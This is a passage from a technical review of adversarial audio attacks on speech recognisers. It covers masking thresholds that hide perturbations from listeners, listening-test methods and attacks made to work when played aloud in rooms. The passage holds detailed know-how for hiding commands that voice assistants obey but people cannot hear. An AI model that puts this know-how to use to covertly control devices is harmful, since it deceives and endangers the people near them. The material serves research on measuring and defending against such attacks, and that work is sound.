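To measure audible noise, Schönherr and colleagues averaged the excess over the threshold across all T frames and N frequencies:

$$\phi=\frac{1}{TN}\sum_{t,k}\max\{D(t,k)-H(t,k),\,0\}$$

The sign here is the reverse of the printed one, because the paper's values of φ fall as the limit tightens, as an excess should. These are the results for speech with forced alignment:

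| Allowance λ | WER against the target, 500 steps | φ | SNR of successful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2.14% | 10.11 dB | 15.88 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 6.53 dB | 17.93 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.43% | 5.49 dB | 21.76 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 3.05 dB | 19.38 dB |

No allowance gives the best φ, but an allowance of 20 dB gives the best SNR, because SNR includes all the power in the perturbation and φ includes only what exceeds the threshold. For example, a perturbation of 55 dB at a frequency where the threshold is 60 dB adds nothing to φ, yet it has more than 3,000 times the power of a perturbation of 20 dB where the threshold is 10 dB. The two measures also use different samples, as φ covers all the test recordings and SNR covers only the successful attacks.

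φ has weaknesses of its own. It is an average over every frequency and frame, so a single tone 70 dB above the threshold counts the same as 70 points that are each 1 dB above it. A listener would certainly notice the tone.

A later experiment suggests that the fall in SNR at the tightest setting was not just a chance result of sampling. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann, 2025) applied the same scaling to networks that remove noise from speech, and added a limit on the Euclidean norm. The attack aimed to make the cleaned-up output contain a different sentence. For one network, the SNR rose from 8.2 dB without thresholds to 12.9 dB with a 20 dB allowance, then fell to 7.9 dB with no allowance. By an automatic measure of speech quality, the recordings with no allowance were also more heavily altered than those with 20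 dB. This may be because the optimiser cannot use the most effective frequencies and keeps adding energy to the few still available. If so, the extra energy helped the attack little, since the WER of the output against the attacker's sentence was 137%.

The attack worked better with music than with speech. With no allowance, the WER after 500 steps was 77% for music and 138% for speech, and φ was lower for music at every setting. Carlini and Wagner had found music harder than speech on DeepSpeech, but they measured the peak level, which includes energy that the music covers, while φ excludes that energy. The recognisers also differ, and the attacker could choose the timing in advance only on Kaldi.

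### Lingvo: a penalty for audible energy

Qin and colleagues made audibility part of the loss. If $\bar p_\delta(k)$ is the perturbation's level at frequency k in a frame of N samples, the penalty for the frame is

$$\ell_\theta=\frac{1}{N/2+1}\sum_{k=0}^{N/2}\max\{\bar p_\delta(k)-\theta(k),\,0\}$$

At 851 Hz, where the threshold is 35 dB, a 42 dB perturbation adds 7 to the sum over frequencies, and a 28 dB perturbation adds nothing. The penalty is this sum divided by 1,025, the number of frequencies. The attack minimises the cross-entropy for the target text plus α times the penalty.

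Minimising both from the start was difficult because it is hard to push a large perturbation below the threshold while still fooling the recogniser. The team therefore split the attack into two stages. The first ignores the threshold and looks for a small perturbation that produces the target text. It starts with a limit of 2,000 steps of the 16-bit scale per sample, and after each success it cuts the limit to 80% of its current value or of the perturbation's peak, whichever is lower. This stage runs for 1,000 iterations.

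The second stage removes the limit on the perturbation's amplitude and runs for 4,000 more iterations with the penalty added. The penalty's weight, α, starts at 0.05. To make the penalty as heavy as possible while the attack still works, the software multiplies α by 1.2 every 20 iterations if the recogniser still outputs the target, and by 0.8 every 50 iterations if it doesn't.

The attack's 100% success rate on 1,000 examples doesn't measure how well the perturbations were hidden, because this procedure lets some energy stay above the threshold when the attack would fail without it. Qin and colleagues do not report how much remained, and rely on listening tests instead.

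The penalty protects quiet passages less than it first appears, because of a change described in their appendix. The logarithms made the optimisation unstable, so the team removed them and compared powers instead of decibels. At 851 Hz, a perturbation at 42 dB against a threshold of 35 dB then adds 10^4.2 − 10^3.5, or about 12,700, to the penalty. In a pause, where the threshold at 3,300 Hz is −5 dB, a perturbation at 15 dB adds only about 31, although it exceeds the threshold by 20 dB. The penalty therefore pushes the optimiser much harder to remove a small excess beneath loud speech than a large one in a pause.

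### Limits, penalties and clipping

The Kaldi attack treats the threshold as a limit and is meant to add no more energy where there is no room left, while the Lingvo attack penalises crossing the threshold. In practice, the Kaldi perturbation can also exceed the threshold, because one step can overshoot it and a change at one frequency spills into its neighbours. Once the gradient is zero at some point, it can't make the perturbation quieter there either. This is why φ is still 3.05 dB with no allowance.

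Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, enforced the threshold more directly. After every gradient step, they scaled down each part of the perturbation's spectrum that was too loud and left its phase alone:

$$\tilde\delta\;\leftarrow\;\tilde\delta\cdot\min\big\{1,\;10^{(\theta-\bar p_\delta)/20}\big\}$$

The methods treat the same point, with a threshold of 35 dB, very differently:

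| Perturbation | Scaled gradient, no allowance | Scaled gradient, 20 dB allowance | Penalty | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 dB | 7 dB of room | 27 dB of room | 0 | no change |
| 42 dB | blocked | 13 dB of room | 7 | reduced to 35 dB |
| 60 dB | blocked | blocked | 25 | reduced to 35 dB |

Schwarzer and colleagues also tried a method related to the penalty method, but it performed worse than clipping. They added temporal masking, which falls to 37% of its initial strength 50 milliseconds after a sound and ends at 100 milliseconds. The masking before each sound is much shorter. They then lowered all thresholds by 12 dB because people could still detect earlier perturbations computed with thresholds of this kind.

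In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) kept the penalty but merged the two stages into one loop and distinguished noise-like maskers from tones. Their attack had a better SNR than Carlini and Wagner's method but a higher WER against the target. They did not compare it with the two-stage attack, so it is unclear whether either change is an improvement.

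People now also use the same methods to stop software from cloning a speaker's voice, by adding perturbations to recordings. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) uses essentially the same penalty as the Lingvo attack. Xu (2026), in *Silence-the-Mimic*, instead enforces the threshold strictly, arguing that penalties are slow to optimise and sensitive to their settings.

The distinction also matters for defences, because some assume that the perturbation stays below the threshold, and an attack that only penalises crossing it may not keep it there. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) describes a defence for spoken dialogue systems that matches its random noise to what an attacker could hide below the threshold, while *Dompteur* removes sound that people should not be able to hear.

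### Where the threshold can mislead

Complete silence contains no maskers, so the threshold in quiet sets the limit and allows almost no perturbation. On the Lingvo scale, a tone at 3,300 Hz would have to be about 101 dB below the strongest frequency. Even if that frequency were a full-volume tone, the perturbation's amplitude would have to be less than a third of one 16-bit step. Under a strict limit, the attacker therefore has to put the target words where the recording already has sound.

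Xu and colleagues got around this by choosing the louder sound last. They started from silence, computed a signal that carried the command by itself, and then searched for musical notes to cover it. Adding the music reduced the average share of characters that three commercial Chinese speech services transcribed correctly from 81.57% to 69.27%. Their search may not have found the best cover because, as printed, it minimises the average absolute difference between the signal's level and the threshold. A signal 7 dB below the threshold therefore scores as badly as one 7 dB above it, and music that hid the command with plenty to spare would score worse than music that barely hid it.

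Hiding a perturbation in a sparse recording, such as a single held note, is nearly as difficult as hiding it in silence. By the formula above, a 70 dB tone at 1,000 Hz raises the threshold noticeably over only about six of the 21 Bark below 8 kHz. Elsewhere, the perturbation must be as quiet as it would be in silence to stay inaudible. A recording of a full musical band hides a perturbation much better.

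The attacker fixes the threshold without knowing how loudly the listener will play the recording. If the listener plays it 20 dB louder than the attacker assumed, a sound that was just inaudible in a pause will be 20 dB above the threshold in quiet. Assigning 95 or 96 dB to the loudest point makes this less likely, since people usually listen to speech at lower levels.

Quieter playback can also expose a perturbation. Two Bark above the 70 dB tone, the masking threshold is 30 dB, so a perturbation just under 30 dB is hidden. Turning everything down by 20 dB leaves the tone at 50 dB and the perturbation at about 10 dB. But a quieter tone masks less of what lies above it in frequency, and the threshold there falls to about 3 dB, so the perturbation could be audible in a very quiet room. Schwarzer and colleagues convert sample values to sound pressure explicitly instead of tying the scale to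 each recording's loudest frequency, but this too assumes a particular playback volume.

Small loudspeakers create a similar problem because they reproduce low frequencies weakly. Suppose an 80 dB sound at 150 Hz hides a perturbation one Bark higher, at about 250 Hz, where the masking threshold is 61 dB. If the loudspeaker weakens the 150 Hz sound by 20 dB but leaves 250 Hz unchanged, the threshold drops to 34 dB, and a perturbation that was right at the old threshold is now 27 dB too loud. Protopopov used a small portable loudspeaker and simulated its frequency response while computing the attack, with masking as one term in the loss. Simulating the loudspeaker helps the perturbation reach the recogniser. To hide it from people too, the attacker would have to compute the threshold from the sound that the loudspeaker produces.

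The most basic problem is that these masking thresholds come from audio compression. An MP3 encoder adds noise without targeting errors in the hearing model, but an optimiser may exploit those errors because it puts energy wherever the model allows it and the recogniser responds. If the model overestimates masking at some frequencies, the perturbation will tend to collect there.

An attacker can also choose the phase of the perturbation. At the frequency of the 1,000 Hz tone, the threshold is 8.4 dB below the tone. A perturbation at that level makes the tone 2.8 dB louder if the two are exactly in step, and 4.2 dB quieter if they are exactly out of step. Listeners can often notice a change of about 1 dB in a steady tone, so they might hear either change even though the perturbation is within the threshold. Lowering the threshold by a further 12 dB, as Schwarzer and colleagues did, would keep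 the change below 1 dB.

Even with that margin, Schwarzer and colleagues made three of four speech denoisers reliably output gibberish, including on nearly clean recordings with background noise 70 dB below the speech. The fourth resisted better because its gradients became too large to use. When they tried to make the denoisers output a chosen sentence, they got at most a faint, robotic trace of it. The attack that succeeded every time on Lingvo was allowed to cross the threshold, so it does not show that an attacker can force a whole sentence on a recogniser while staying strictly below it.

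## What listeners notice, and how it is measured

A masking threshold predicts what people will hear, but only a listening test can check the prediction. Papers that report such tests often call an attack imperceptible or stealthy, which can mean any of four things:

- Listeners cannot tell the adversarial example from the original recording.
- Listeners hear something extra but do not find it suspicious.
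- Listeners cannot understand the text that the attacker has hidden.
- Listeners can still understand the original speech.

If nobody can tell the two recordings apart, and the original was clear and unsuspicious, the other three claims also hold. Some of those three can hold while others fail. Schönherr and colleagues mention that Amazon's devices have reacted to a purchase command in television commercials. Viewers understand every word of such a command and have no reason to be suspicious. The command in the commercials is ordinary speech, but an attacker could also disguise an audible command as a line of dialogue.

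A loud perturbation can make the original speech unintelligible without revealing any hidden text. *Attacks Using Vocal Masks* overlays a sentence with a reversed copy of itself and has no target text for listeners to detect. When the copy was as loud as the sentence, human transcripts had a word error rate of 77% against the original. More often, the speech stays clear beneath an audible hiss.

*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) uses paid online listeners only to test whether its recordings are plausible, which it calls a weaker requirement than imperceptibility. It argues that a proper test of imperceptibility needs a soundproof chamber and controlled headphones, because researchers can't control the hearing or equipment of people they recruit online.

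### Three questions about the same attack

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge their masked attack on Lingvo. They removed three who failed questions with obvious answers. Each person answered one of three questions for 20 clips or pairs of clips. They wore headphones and could replay the audio as often as they liked. For comparison, the team used Carlini and Wagner's method to make adversarial examples with the same target texts.

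| Question | Answer counted | No perturbation | Carlini and Wagner | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any background noise? | yes | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Which of these two clips sounds more natural? | the original | 50% by chance | 82% | 66% |
| Are these two clips identical? | yes | 85% | 24% | 76% |

The figures become easier to compare after a correction for guessing. Suppose that a listener really hears the perturbation in a share h of cases, and otherwise answers as if there were none. If g is the rate of "detections" without a perturbation, the observed rate is

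$$h+(1-h)\,g$$

For the masked attack, h is about 5% for the question about noise, 32% for the choice of the more natural clip and 11% for the question about identical clips. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, the corresponding values are 58%, 64% and 72%. The model is crude, but it shows that the wording of the question matters most when the perturbation is faint.

People who hear a single clip have to compare it with their idea of a normal recording, and ordinary recordings also contain some noise. A small difference is easier to notice when they have a second clip for comparison. Even then, someone with only a vague impression of a difference may answer "identical". A forced choice between two answers makes them use that impression, and their score rises above 50% if it is right more often than wrong.

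Qin and colleagues considered the question about noise the most representative of a real attack, because a victim would not normally have the original for comparison. The question is a reasonable test of whether a recording arouses suspicion, though people listen more closely when a researcher asks them about noise. It doesn't show that the perturbation is undetectable, and the 66% preference for the original is evidence that listeners can detect it.

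Listeners' answers also depend on the other clips in the test. When the team repeated the question about noise with much noisier adversarial examples, designed to still work when played aloud in a room, listeners reported noise in only 6% of the clean clips, compared with 19% before. A figure for adversarial clips therefore needs to be compared with the figure for clean clips from the same session.

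### Whether people still understand the speech

Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 people at their university to type what they heard over headphones in a soundproofed chamber. Each person listened to 21 clips: nine originals, nine adversarial examples from the Kaldi attack and three recordings of the perturbation alone. The average WER against the original text was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the adversarial examples. Both figures are high because the listeners were not native speakers and the newspaper sentences were difficult.

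This is good evidence that the perturbation did not make the speech harder to understand. It is only weak evidence about whether listeners noticed the perturbation, because their task was to write down words, which people can do through a clearly audible hiss.

The vocal-mask study also measured understanding, and compared people with several recognisers. These are the word error rates against the original text:

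| Level of the reversed speech | People | DeepSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 7% | 13% |
| 20 dB quieter than the original | 8% | 23% |
| 15 dB quieter | 10% | 35% |
| 10 dB quieter | 28% | 63% |
| 5 dB quieter | 36% | 82% |
| Equally loud | 77% | 103% |

At 15 dB below the original, the reversed voice disrupted DeepSpeech's transcription much more than people's, although people could probably hear it. People also had a WER of 10% on clips made with Carlini and Wagner's method, and Qin's listeners often reported noise in clips of this kind. The small differences in the table mean little, however. There were seven types of recording and seven listeners, each of whom transcribed 34 files of a single type. If each type went to a different listener, the gap between 7% and 10% could simply be a difference between two listeners.

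In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) asked 23 people to label 1,500 single-word clips that had fooled a small speech classifier. The attack needs no gradients and altered only the eight lowest bits of some samples in each clip. Listeners chose the original word for 89% of the clips, the attacker's word for 0.6% and something else for 9.4%. The paper gives no figure for clean clips, so it is unclear how many of these errors the attack caused.

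Other studies with the same collection of spoken commands suggest that many of the errors would have happened anyway. In *SirenAttack* (2019), people recognised 93.5% of the clean clips and 92.0% of the adversarial ones. Vadillo and Santana recorded nine errors on 110 clean clips and four on 106 adversarial ones. In the *SirenAttack* study, 38.5% of participants found the adversarial clips a little noisy and 10.5% found them noisy. The paper still concludes that the attack is stealthy, partly because few participants thought the noise came from the recordings. Their answers support the claim that the noise doesn't make listeners suspicious, but don't show that it is inaudible.

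### Whether people understand the hidden text

The transcripts from Schönherr's listeners did not resemble the attacker's sentences. Their WER against the hidden text was far above 100%, and the few matching words were short ones, such as "is" and "the", that also occurred in the original. Nobody recognised any speech when the perturbation was played alone. This is stronger evidence that people can't understand the hidden text, because no louder voice was covering the perturbation.

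People may still understand part of a message that they cannot write down. Lepori and Firestone (2022), in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, tested this with noise-like commands made by the method that Carlini, Mishra and colleagues had used against Sphinx. One group of 100 people could replay the commands freely but transcribed none correctly. Another group heard each command forwards and backwards and correctly identified which version contained English 70.6% of the time. A third group heard one clip at a time and correctly classified 62.2% as speech or non-speech.

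Playing a sound backwards also changes how it starts and fades, so listeners might have told the clips apart without hearing any speech in them. Lepori and Firestone therefore ran further experiments, in which people completed familiar phrases and solved simple sums posed in these commands. The commands were played alone, not under another voice, so the results may not apply to masked perturbations. But they show that a failed transcription is weak evidence that a listener has understood nothing, since someone who catches only "9-1-1" may still know what the phone is about to do.

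### Ratings of sound quality

Schönherr and colleagues also ran a MUSHRA (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor) test, in which listeners compare several versions of a recording with the original and rate each from 0 to 100. The versions include an unlabelled copy of the original, called the hidden reference, and a poor version, called the anchor. The team used an adversarial example computed without masking thresholds as the anchor.

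Thirty people each rated nine recordings, three each of speech, music and birdsong. The team excluded three participants who rated the hidden reference below 90 or the anchor above 90 in more than 15% of tests, which meant at least two of the nine.

The remaining 27 listeners almost always gave the hidden reference 100 points and usually rated the adversarial examples lower, so they could generally hear a difference when comparing them directly. They rated the masked examples significantly higher than the anchor. For one birdsong recording, many rated the masked examples above 80 points and nearly as high as the original.

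The examples with no allowance above the threshold had the highest average rating, but only their difference from those with a 40 dB allowance was significant. This is weak evidence for using φ, the measure of noise above the threshold, rather than SNR, which was highest with the 20 dB allowance.

MUSHRA measures how much worse a recording sounds, and Vadillo and Santana point out that researchers use it mainly for intermediate quality and have other tests for small impairments. The exclusion rule removes people who don't hear a problem with the anchor, so the results can't show what share of the public would notice an attack. The choice of anchor may also affect the ratings, so scores from different studies may not be comparable. *Dompteur*, for example, required an anchor noisier than all its adversarial examples, which could make those examples sound better by comparison.

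### The same perturbation in quiet and loud recordings

Vadillo and Santana tested perturbations that each work on many recordings of one spoken command. Eighteen people listened to clips divided into three groups by the loudness of the original. In an ABX test, a listener hears the clean and altered clips as A and B, in either order, then hears a third clip, X, and says whether it is the same as A or B. A listener who guesses will be right about 50% of the time.

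| Original recording | Correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 35 of 36 (97.2%) | 85 to 99% |
| Medium | 33 of 36 (91.7%) | 78 to 98% |
| Loud | 20 of 36 (55.6%) | 38 to 72% |

Most of these perturbations met the usual −32 dB limit, yet listeners identified them almost every time in the quiet and medium clips.

The same people rated how natural individual clips sounded, on a scale where 1 meant a clearly artificial disturbance and 5 meant none. This comes closer to testing whether listeners would suspect tampering, because the scale allows for ordinary noise from a poor microphone. The listeners gave 4 or 5 to 65.5% of the clean clips and 33% of the adversarial ones. Among the quiet recordings, 86.9% of the adversarial clips scored 1 or 2, compared with 14.7% of the clean clips. Among the loud ones, adversarial clips scored 4 or 5 slightly more often than clean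 clips.

With only six people in each loudness group, these percentages are imprecise, but the difference between quiet and loud clips is too large to be sampling error. In a journal version with 36 participants, the same two researchers (Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida, 2022) again concluded that the conventional measures do not reliably indicate what people perceive.

### What automatic scores measure

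Listening tests take time and money, so many researchers use software instead. Jati and colleagues, for example, judged their attacks on speaker recognition by PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), though they acknowledged that human ratings can be more accurate. PESQ, which was developed to assess telephone transmission, compares a degraded recording with the original and predicts the average quality rating that listeners would give, on a scale from −0.5 to 4.5.

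STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) predicts how well people will understand noisy or processed speech. It measures how closely the rise and fall of the level in each frequency band matches the original, and gives a score normally between 0 and 1. ViSQOL (Virtual Speech Quality Objective Listener) compares small patches of the original and processed spectrograms and converts their similarity into a quality rating from 1 to 5. Its developers designed it largely for internet calls, and later versions also handle music.

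In *TransferBreaker* (2026), about four hours of Polish speech with a steady perturbation at an SNR of 27 dB scored 0.97 on STOI but only 3.0 on PESQ. The paper attributes the lower PESQ mainly to noise in the silences between words, which it accepts people may faintly hear. STOI estimates how intelligible the original speech remains, so a score near 1 is not evidence that a perturbation is inaudible.

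PESQ can be a good guide to perceived quality. In *Attacking UTMOS* (2026), which attacks a network that rates speech quality, 14 people each rated 80 clips, and their ratings correlated with PESQ at 0.90 across clips. Their ratings of the attacked clips also differed significantly from their ratings of the originals, and the paper concludes that it did not achieve an attack that fully preserves quality. A high correlation over a wide range of quality does not show that PESQ can distinguish a barely audible perturbation from an inaudible one, and no PESQ value marks that boundary.

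The evidence on music is less encouraging. For *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, 200 volunteers rated the similarity of 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips. Existing measures had a rank correlation with these ratings, where 1 means exactly the same order, of between 0.18 for SNR and 0.35 for the best. When people instead chose which of two altered clips was closer to the original, the best existing measure reached 0.44 and the paper's own model reached 0.65.

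The study simulated attacks with random noise, compression and changes of pitch or speed, not with perturbations computed against a model. A small change of speed can greatly lower the SNR while the music still sounds much the same, which may explain part of the low correlation. The study did not test PESQ, STOI or ViSQOL. Finding out whether any of them predicts detection would require comparing each clip's score with its ABX results. In an article from the University of the Basque Country, Vadillo says that different kinds of audio will probably need different measures.

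### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

When a study has few answers, chance can plausibly explain quite a large difference, so a significance test can miss a real one. Vadillo and Santana found that 20 correct answers out of 36 were not significantly better than guessing (p ≈ 0.31), and concluded that people could not distinguish the loud clips. But the confidence interval for the true rate of correct answers reaches 72%. With 36 trials, listeners need at least 24 correct answers for significance at the 5% level, and listeners with a true rate of 65% would fall short about half the time.

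Qin and colleagues also report that people heard noise in 23% of masked clips and 19% of clean clips, a difference that was not significant. If each percentage came from 200 independent answers, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −4 to +12 percentage points. That range would include no effect, but also, at its upper end, one extra report of noise for every eight or nine clips. The real uncertainty is larger because answers from the same person are not independent.

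To support a claim of inaudibility, researchers should decide beforehand how much detection they would accept, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. If the limit in an ABX test is 55% and listeners score exactly 50%, this takes about 400 independent trials. Results for individual listeners and clips also matter, because if one person in ten always hears the perturbation and the other nine guess, the average is still only 55%.

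The test should include pairs of identical clips, to show how often people imagine a difference. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) gave 35 participants 30 pairs each, nine of them identical, with no time limit. Pairs with a faint but definitely audible noise would show whether participants could hear a faint difference on their equipment. Researchers also need to set and report the playback level, since masking depends on it. The screen should not reveal the answer, but the survey by Ettenhofer and colleagues used an audio player that displayed a small picture of each recording over time.

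The clips in a listening test should be a random sample of those used to calculate the attack's reported success rate. Schönherr and colleagues tested only examples that had succeeded within 500 steps, and *Dompteur* selected examples with the highest SNR. Such choices can leave out difficult recordings, where an attack usually needs more noise.

The other claims need different tests. To test whether clips arouse suspicion, researchers should play them to people who don't know about the attack, and only afterwards ask whether they noticed anything and what they thought it was. To test whether the original speech remains intelligible, researchers should have each person transcribe both clean and altered clips, with different sentences so that nobody can rely on memory. To test whether listeners can hear hidden text, *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) offers a useful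 sequence of questions, first whether they heard anything abnormal, then whether they heard any words, and finally which of eight phrases the recording contained.

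## Perturbations that work in any room or on any recording

An attacker who feeds a file directly into a recogniser knows exactly what the recogniser will receive. The attacker no longer knows this if a loudspeaker plays the file in a room, or if the aim is to disrupt speech that nobody has spoken yet. Researchers have approached both problems by computing one perturbation that minimises the average loss over many possible rooms or recordings.

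### One average, two uses

Let a stand for one set of playback conditions, such as a particular room with some background noise, and a(x + δ) for what the microphone records there. The attacker assumes a distribution $\mathcal A$ over such conditions and looks for the perturbation that solves

$$\min_\delta\;\mathbb E_{a\sim\mathcal A}\big[L\big(a(x+\delta),\,t\big)\big]\quad\text{such that}\quad D(\delta)\le\varepsilon$$

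where L is the loss for the target text t, for example the CTC loss. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation. It comes from work on images. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *IMPERIO*, cite a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle from almost every angle.

If the recording itself is unknown, the attacker averages over recordings drawn from a collection $\mathcal X$ instead:

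$$\min_\delta\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal X}\big[L(x+\delta,\,t)\big]\quad\text{such that}\quad D(\delta)\le\varepsilon$$

A universal perturbation is a single signal that works on many recordings, including ones the attacker did not use to compute it.

Suppose an attacker tries two perturbations in three rooms, and the recogniser outputs the target whenever the loss is below 10, as DeepSpeech did. Perturbation A has losses of 2, 40 and 60, so it works only in the first room. Perturbation B has losses of 8, 9 and 9, so it works in all three. An attacker who considered only the first room would choose A, but averaging the loss over all three rooms favours B, whose average is about 9 compared with 34 for A.

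The average loss is only a substitute for the success rate, though. A perturbation with losses of 2, 2 and 50 in three rooms has an average of 18, which is worse than one with a loss of 12 in every room, yet the first works in two rooms and the second works in none.

Nobody can compute the loss for every possible room, so the software draws one or a few at random for each gradient step. Each step suits only those rooms, but the resulting errors largely cancel out over many steps.

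The attack in *PhantomSound* (2023) also averages over timing. The perturbation may arrive early or late, so the attack minimises the average loss over N different offsets. Because it estimates gradients by querying the recogniser, each estimate takes N times as many queries.

### What a room does to a recording

A clap in an empty room reaches a microphone first by the direct path and then as a series of weaker echoes from the walls, floor and ceiling. What the microphone records after an ideal, instantaneous clap is the room impulse response r. A loudspeaker in effect produces one such clap for every sample, each with its own echoes, and the microphone records their sum:

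$$(x*r)(n)=\sum_{m=0}^{M-1} r(m)\,x(n-m)$$

This operation is convolution, and M is the length of the response in samples.

If a room's response has a single echo, half as strong as the direct sound and 100 samples later, the microphone records x(n) + 0.5 x(n − 100) when x(n) is played. At a 16 kHz sampling rate, the delay is about 6 milliseconds, which corresponds to an extra path of about 2 metres. A 160 Hz tone repeats every 100 samples, so its echo arrives in step and makes it 1.5 times as strong. At 240 Hz, the echo arrives exactly out of step and halves the tone. This pattern of boosts and cuts repeats every 160 Hz.

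A real room produces many echoes, which depend on the positions of the loudspeaker, microphone, furniture and people. The usual measure of reverberation is T₆₀, the time a sound takes to fall by 60 dB. With a T₆₀ of 0.4 seconds, the room's impulse response lasts about 6,400 samples at 16 kHz, and the echoes of one syllable overlap with the next.

The room's filtering changes the features, and a perturbation that only just produces the target text fails because it has no margin for such changes. The room filters the speech and the perturbation alike, so the perturbation does not simply become too quiet relative to the speech.

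Convolution is easy to include in an attack because its derivative is simple. Changing sample m of the file changes sample n of the recording by r(n − m) times as much. Schönherr and colleagues therefore added the room's convolution as an extra layer in front of the recogniser and carried the gradient back through it to the audio file.

The attacker can simulate rooms instead of measuring them. The image source method, a standard simulation, treats each echo as sound from a mirror image of the loudspeaker behind a wall. Its only inputs are the room's dimensions, its reverberation time and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone.

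### The cost of robustness

Carlini and Wagner tested whether adversarial examples could survive random noise and MP3 compression, without playing them in a room. They made examples that survived random noise at −30 dB by averaging over the noise, but the perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder than in an ordinary attack. To survive MP3 compression, it had to be about 15 dB louder. These increases multiply the perturbation's amplitude by 3.2 and 5.6. Added to the ordinary attack's mean of −31 dB, they would bring the perturbation's peak to about 9% and 16% of the speech's peak. Carlini and Wagner do not say how many recordings the 10 dB and 15 dB figures are based on.

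Carlini and Wagner also needed a workaround for MP3 compression, because the encoder rounds its values, so its output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. They ran the real compression to compute the loss, but calculated the gradient as if compression left the sound unchanged. Individual steps were probably wrong, but on average they pointed in a useful direction.

None of this was enough for playback through the air, which Carlini and Wagner left as an open question. Qin and colleagues tested this in simulated rooms, attacking Lingvo with 100 LibriSpeech recordings. They drew 1,000 random rooms for computing the attack and another 100 from the same distribution for testing it. They first found a perturbation that worked in one random room, then raised the limit on its amplitude by 300 or 400 steps of the 16-bit scale and required it to work in several random rooms at once. In a third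 version, they also pushed the perturbation towards the masking threshold.

| Audio in simulated rooms | Exact transcriptions | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech, against the original text | 31% | 15% |
| Attacks computed without rooms | 0% | – |
| Robust attack, limit raised by 300 steps | 63% | 14% |
| Robust attack, limit raised by 400 steps | 65% | 14% |
| Robust attack with masking | 50% | 23% |

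For the robust attacks, both columns refer to the attacker's text. Lingvo output that text for 63% of the robust examples but transcribed only 31% of the ordinary recordings without error, probably because gradient descent had adapted the adversarial examples, but not the ordinary recordings, to rooms of this kind.

The 50% success rate for the masked version may be too high, because it appears to cover only the 81% of robust examples for which masking worked. The other 19% did not fool the recogniser in eight randomly chosen rooms at any point in the optimisation. If the rate does exclude them, the attack succeeded in about 40% of all attempts.

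Qin and colleagues then repeated their three listening tests:

| Question | Robust | Robust with masking |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners who heard noise in a single clip | 100% | 83% |
| Listeners who picked out the original from a pair | 97% | 89% |
| Listeners who judged the clip different from the original | 95% | 71% |

Listeners who compared the two versions directly found the masked one less distorted 91% of the time. But making the attack robust cancelled most of masking's benefit. After the same correction for guessing as before, people heard the noise in about 82% of the masked robust clips, compared with 5% for the masked attack that works only on files.

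These rooms were simulated, and Qin and colleagues write that their examples do not yet fully work over the air. The test rooms differed from the training rooms, but the same simulator generated both. A real loudspeaker and microphone add distortion and noise that a simulation of echoes leaves out.

### Playback in real rooms

Three studies played adversarial examples through loudspeakers, with very different tasks and definitions of success:

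| | *CommanderSong* | Yakura and Sakuma | *IMPERIO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | Kaldi | DeepSpeech | Kaldi |
| Target | commands of 10 and 12 words | phrases of 2 or 3 words | arbitrary text |
| Rooms | one meeting room | one meeting room | a laboratory and three other rooms |
| Distance | 1.5 m | about 0.5 m | about 3 m in the laboratory |
| Success | 60 to 96% of words | all playings of six selected examples | 0 to 5 of 20 examples |
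| SNR | 1.3 to 1.7 dB | 0.2 to 13.4 dB | 1.2 to 11.5 dB on average, segmental |

*CommanderSong* added random noise while computing the perturbation, to represent the equipment's electronic noise and distortion, but did not simulate a room. It then played the songs over three loudspeakers in a 16 by 8 metre room and recorded them with a phone.

*CommanderSong* defines the success rate as the share of the command's words that Kaldi recognises. This is much more lenient than requiring an exact match, since a rate of 90% for the ten-word command could mean that one word was wrong every time it was played. The perturbations were also loud, at about 70% of the song's power. When the same two commands were fed in as files, the SNR was 15.8 and 14.8 dB, so the perturbations for playback were about 14 dB louder relative to the song. That is close to the increase Carlini and Wagner needed for their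 attack to survive MP3 compression.

About 65% of the 204 people in an online listening test heard something abnormal in the over-the-air songs. Many of them blamed the loudspeaker or thought it sounded like a radio, and nobody in the test identified any word of the hidden command.

*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, by Yakura and Sakuma, has the highest success rate of the three. They hid three short phrases in two four-second music clips, a cello solo and a pop song. They averaged over 615 measured room responses, added random noise and restricted the perturbation to frequencies that the equipment reproduces well. For each of the six combinations of phrase and clip, they found an example that DeepSpeech transcribed as the target all ten times it was played through a loudspeaker. The same examples worked every time over FM radio.

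They chose these examples after playing them, so the reported result is better than an attacker could expect. For each combination, they played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the quietest version that never failed. An attacker without access to the room would have to choose a version in some other way. Even without this selection, ten successes in ten playings would be compatible with a true success rate of about 70%.

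Yakura and Sakuma also tested how much averaging over rooms helped. With the easiest phrase and all three techniques, the SNR was 9.3 dB for the cello and 11.8 dB for the song. Without the room responses, the attack still worked, but the SNR fell to −4.2 and −3.8 dB, so the perturbation had more than twice the power of the music. Averaging over rooms therefore raised the SNR by about 14 to 16 dB. Without random noise, no combination of techniques worked. This may be one reason Qin's examples, which were computed with simulated reverberation, did not fully work in real rooms.

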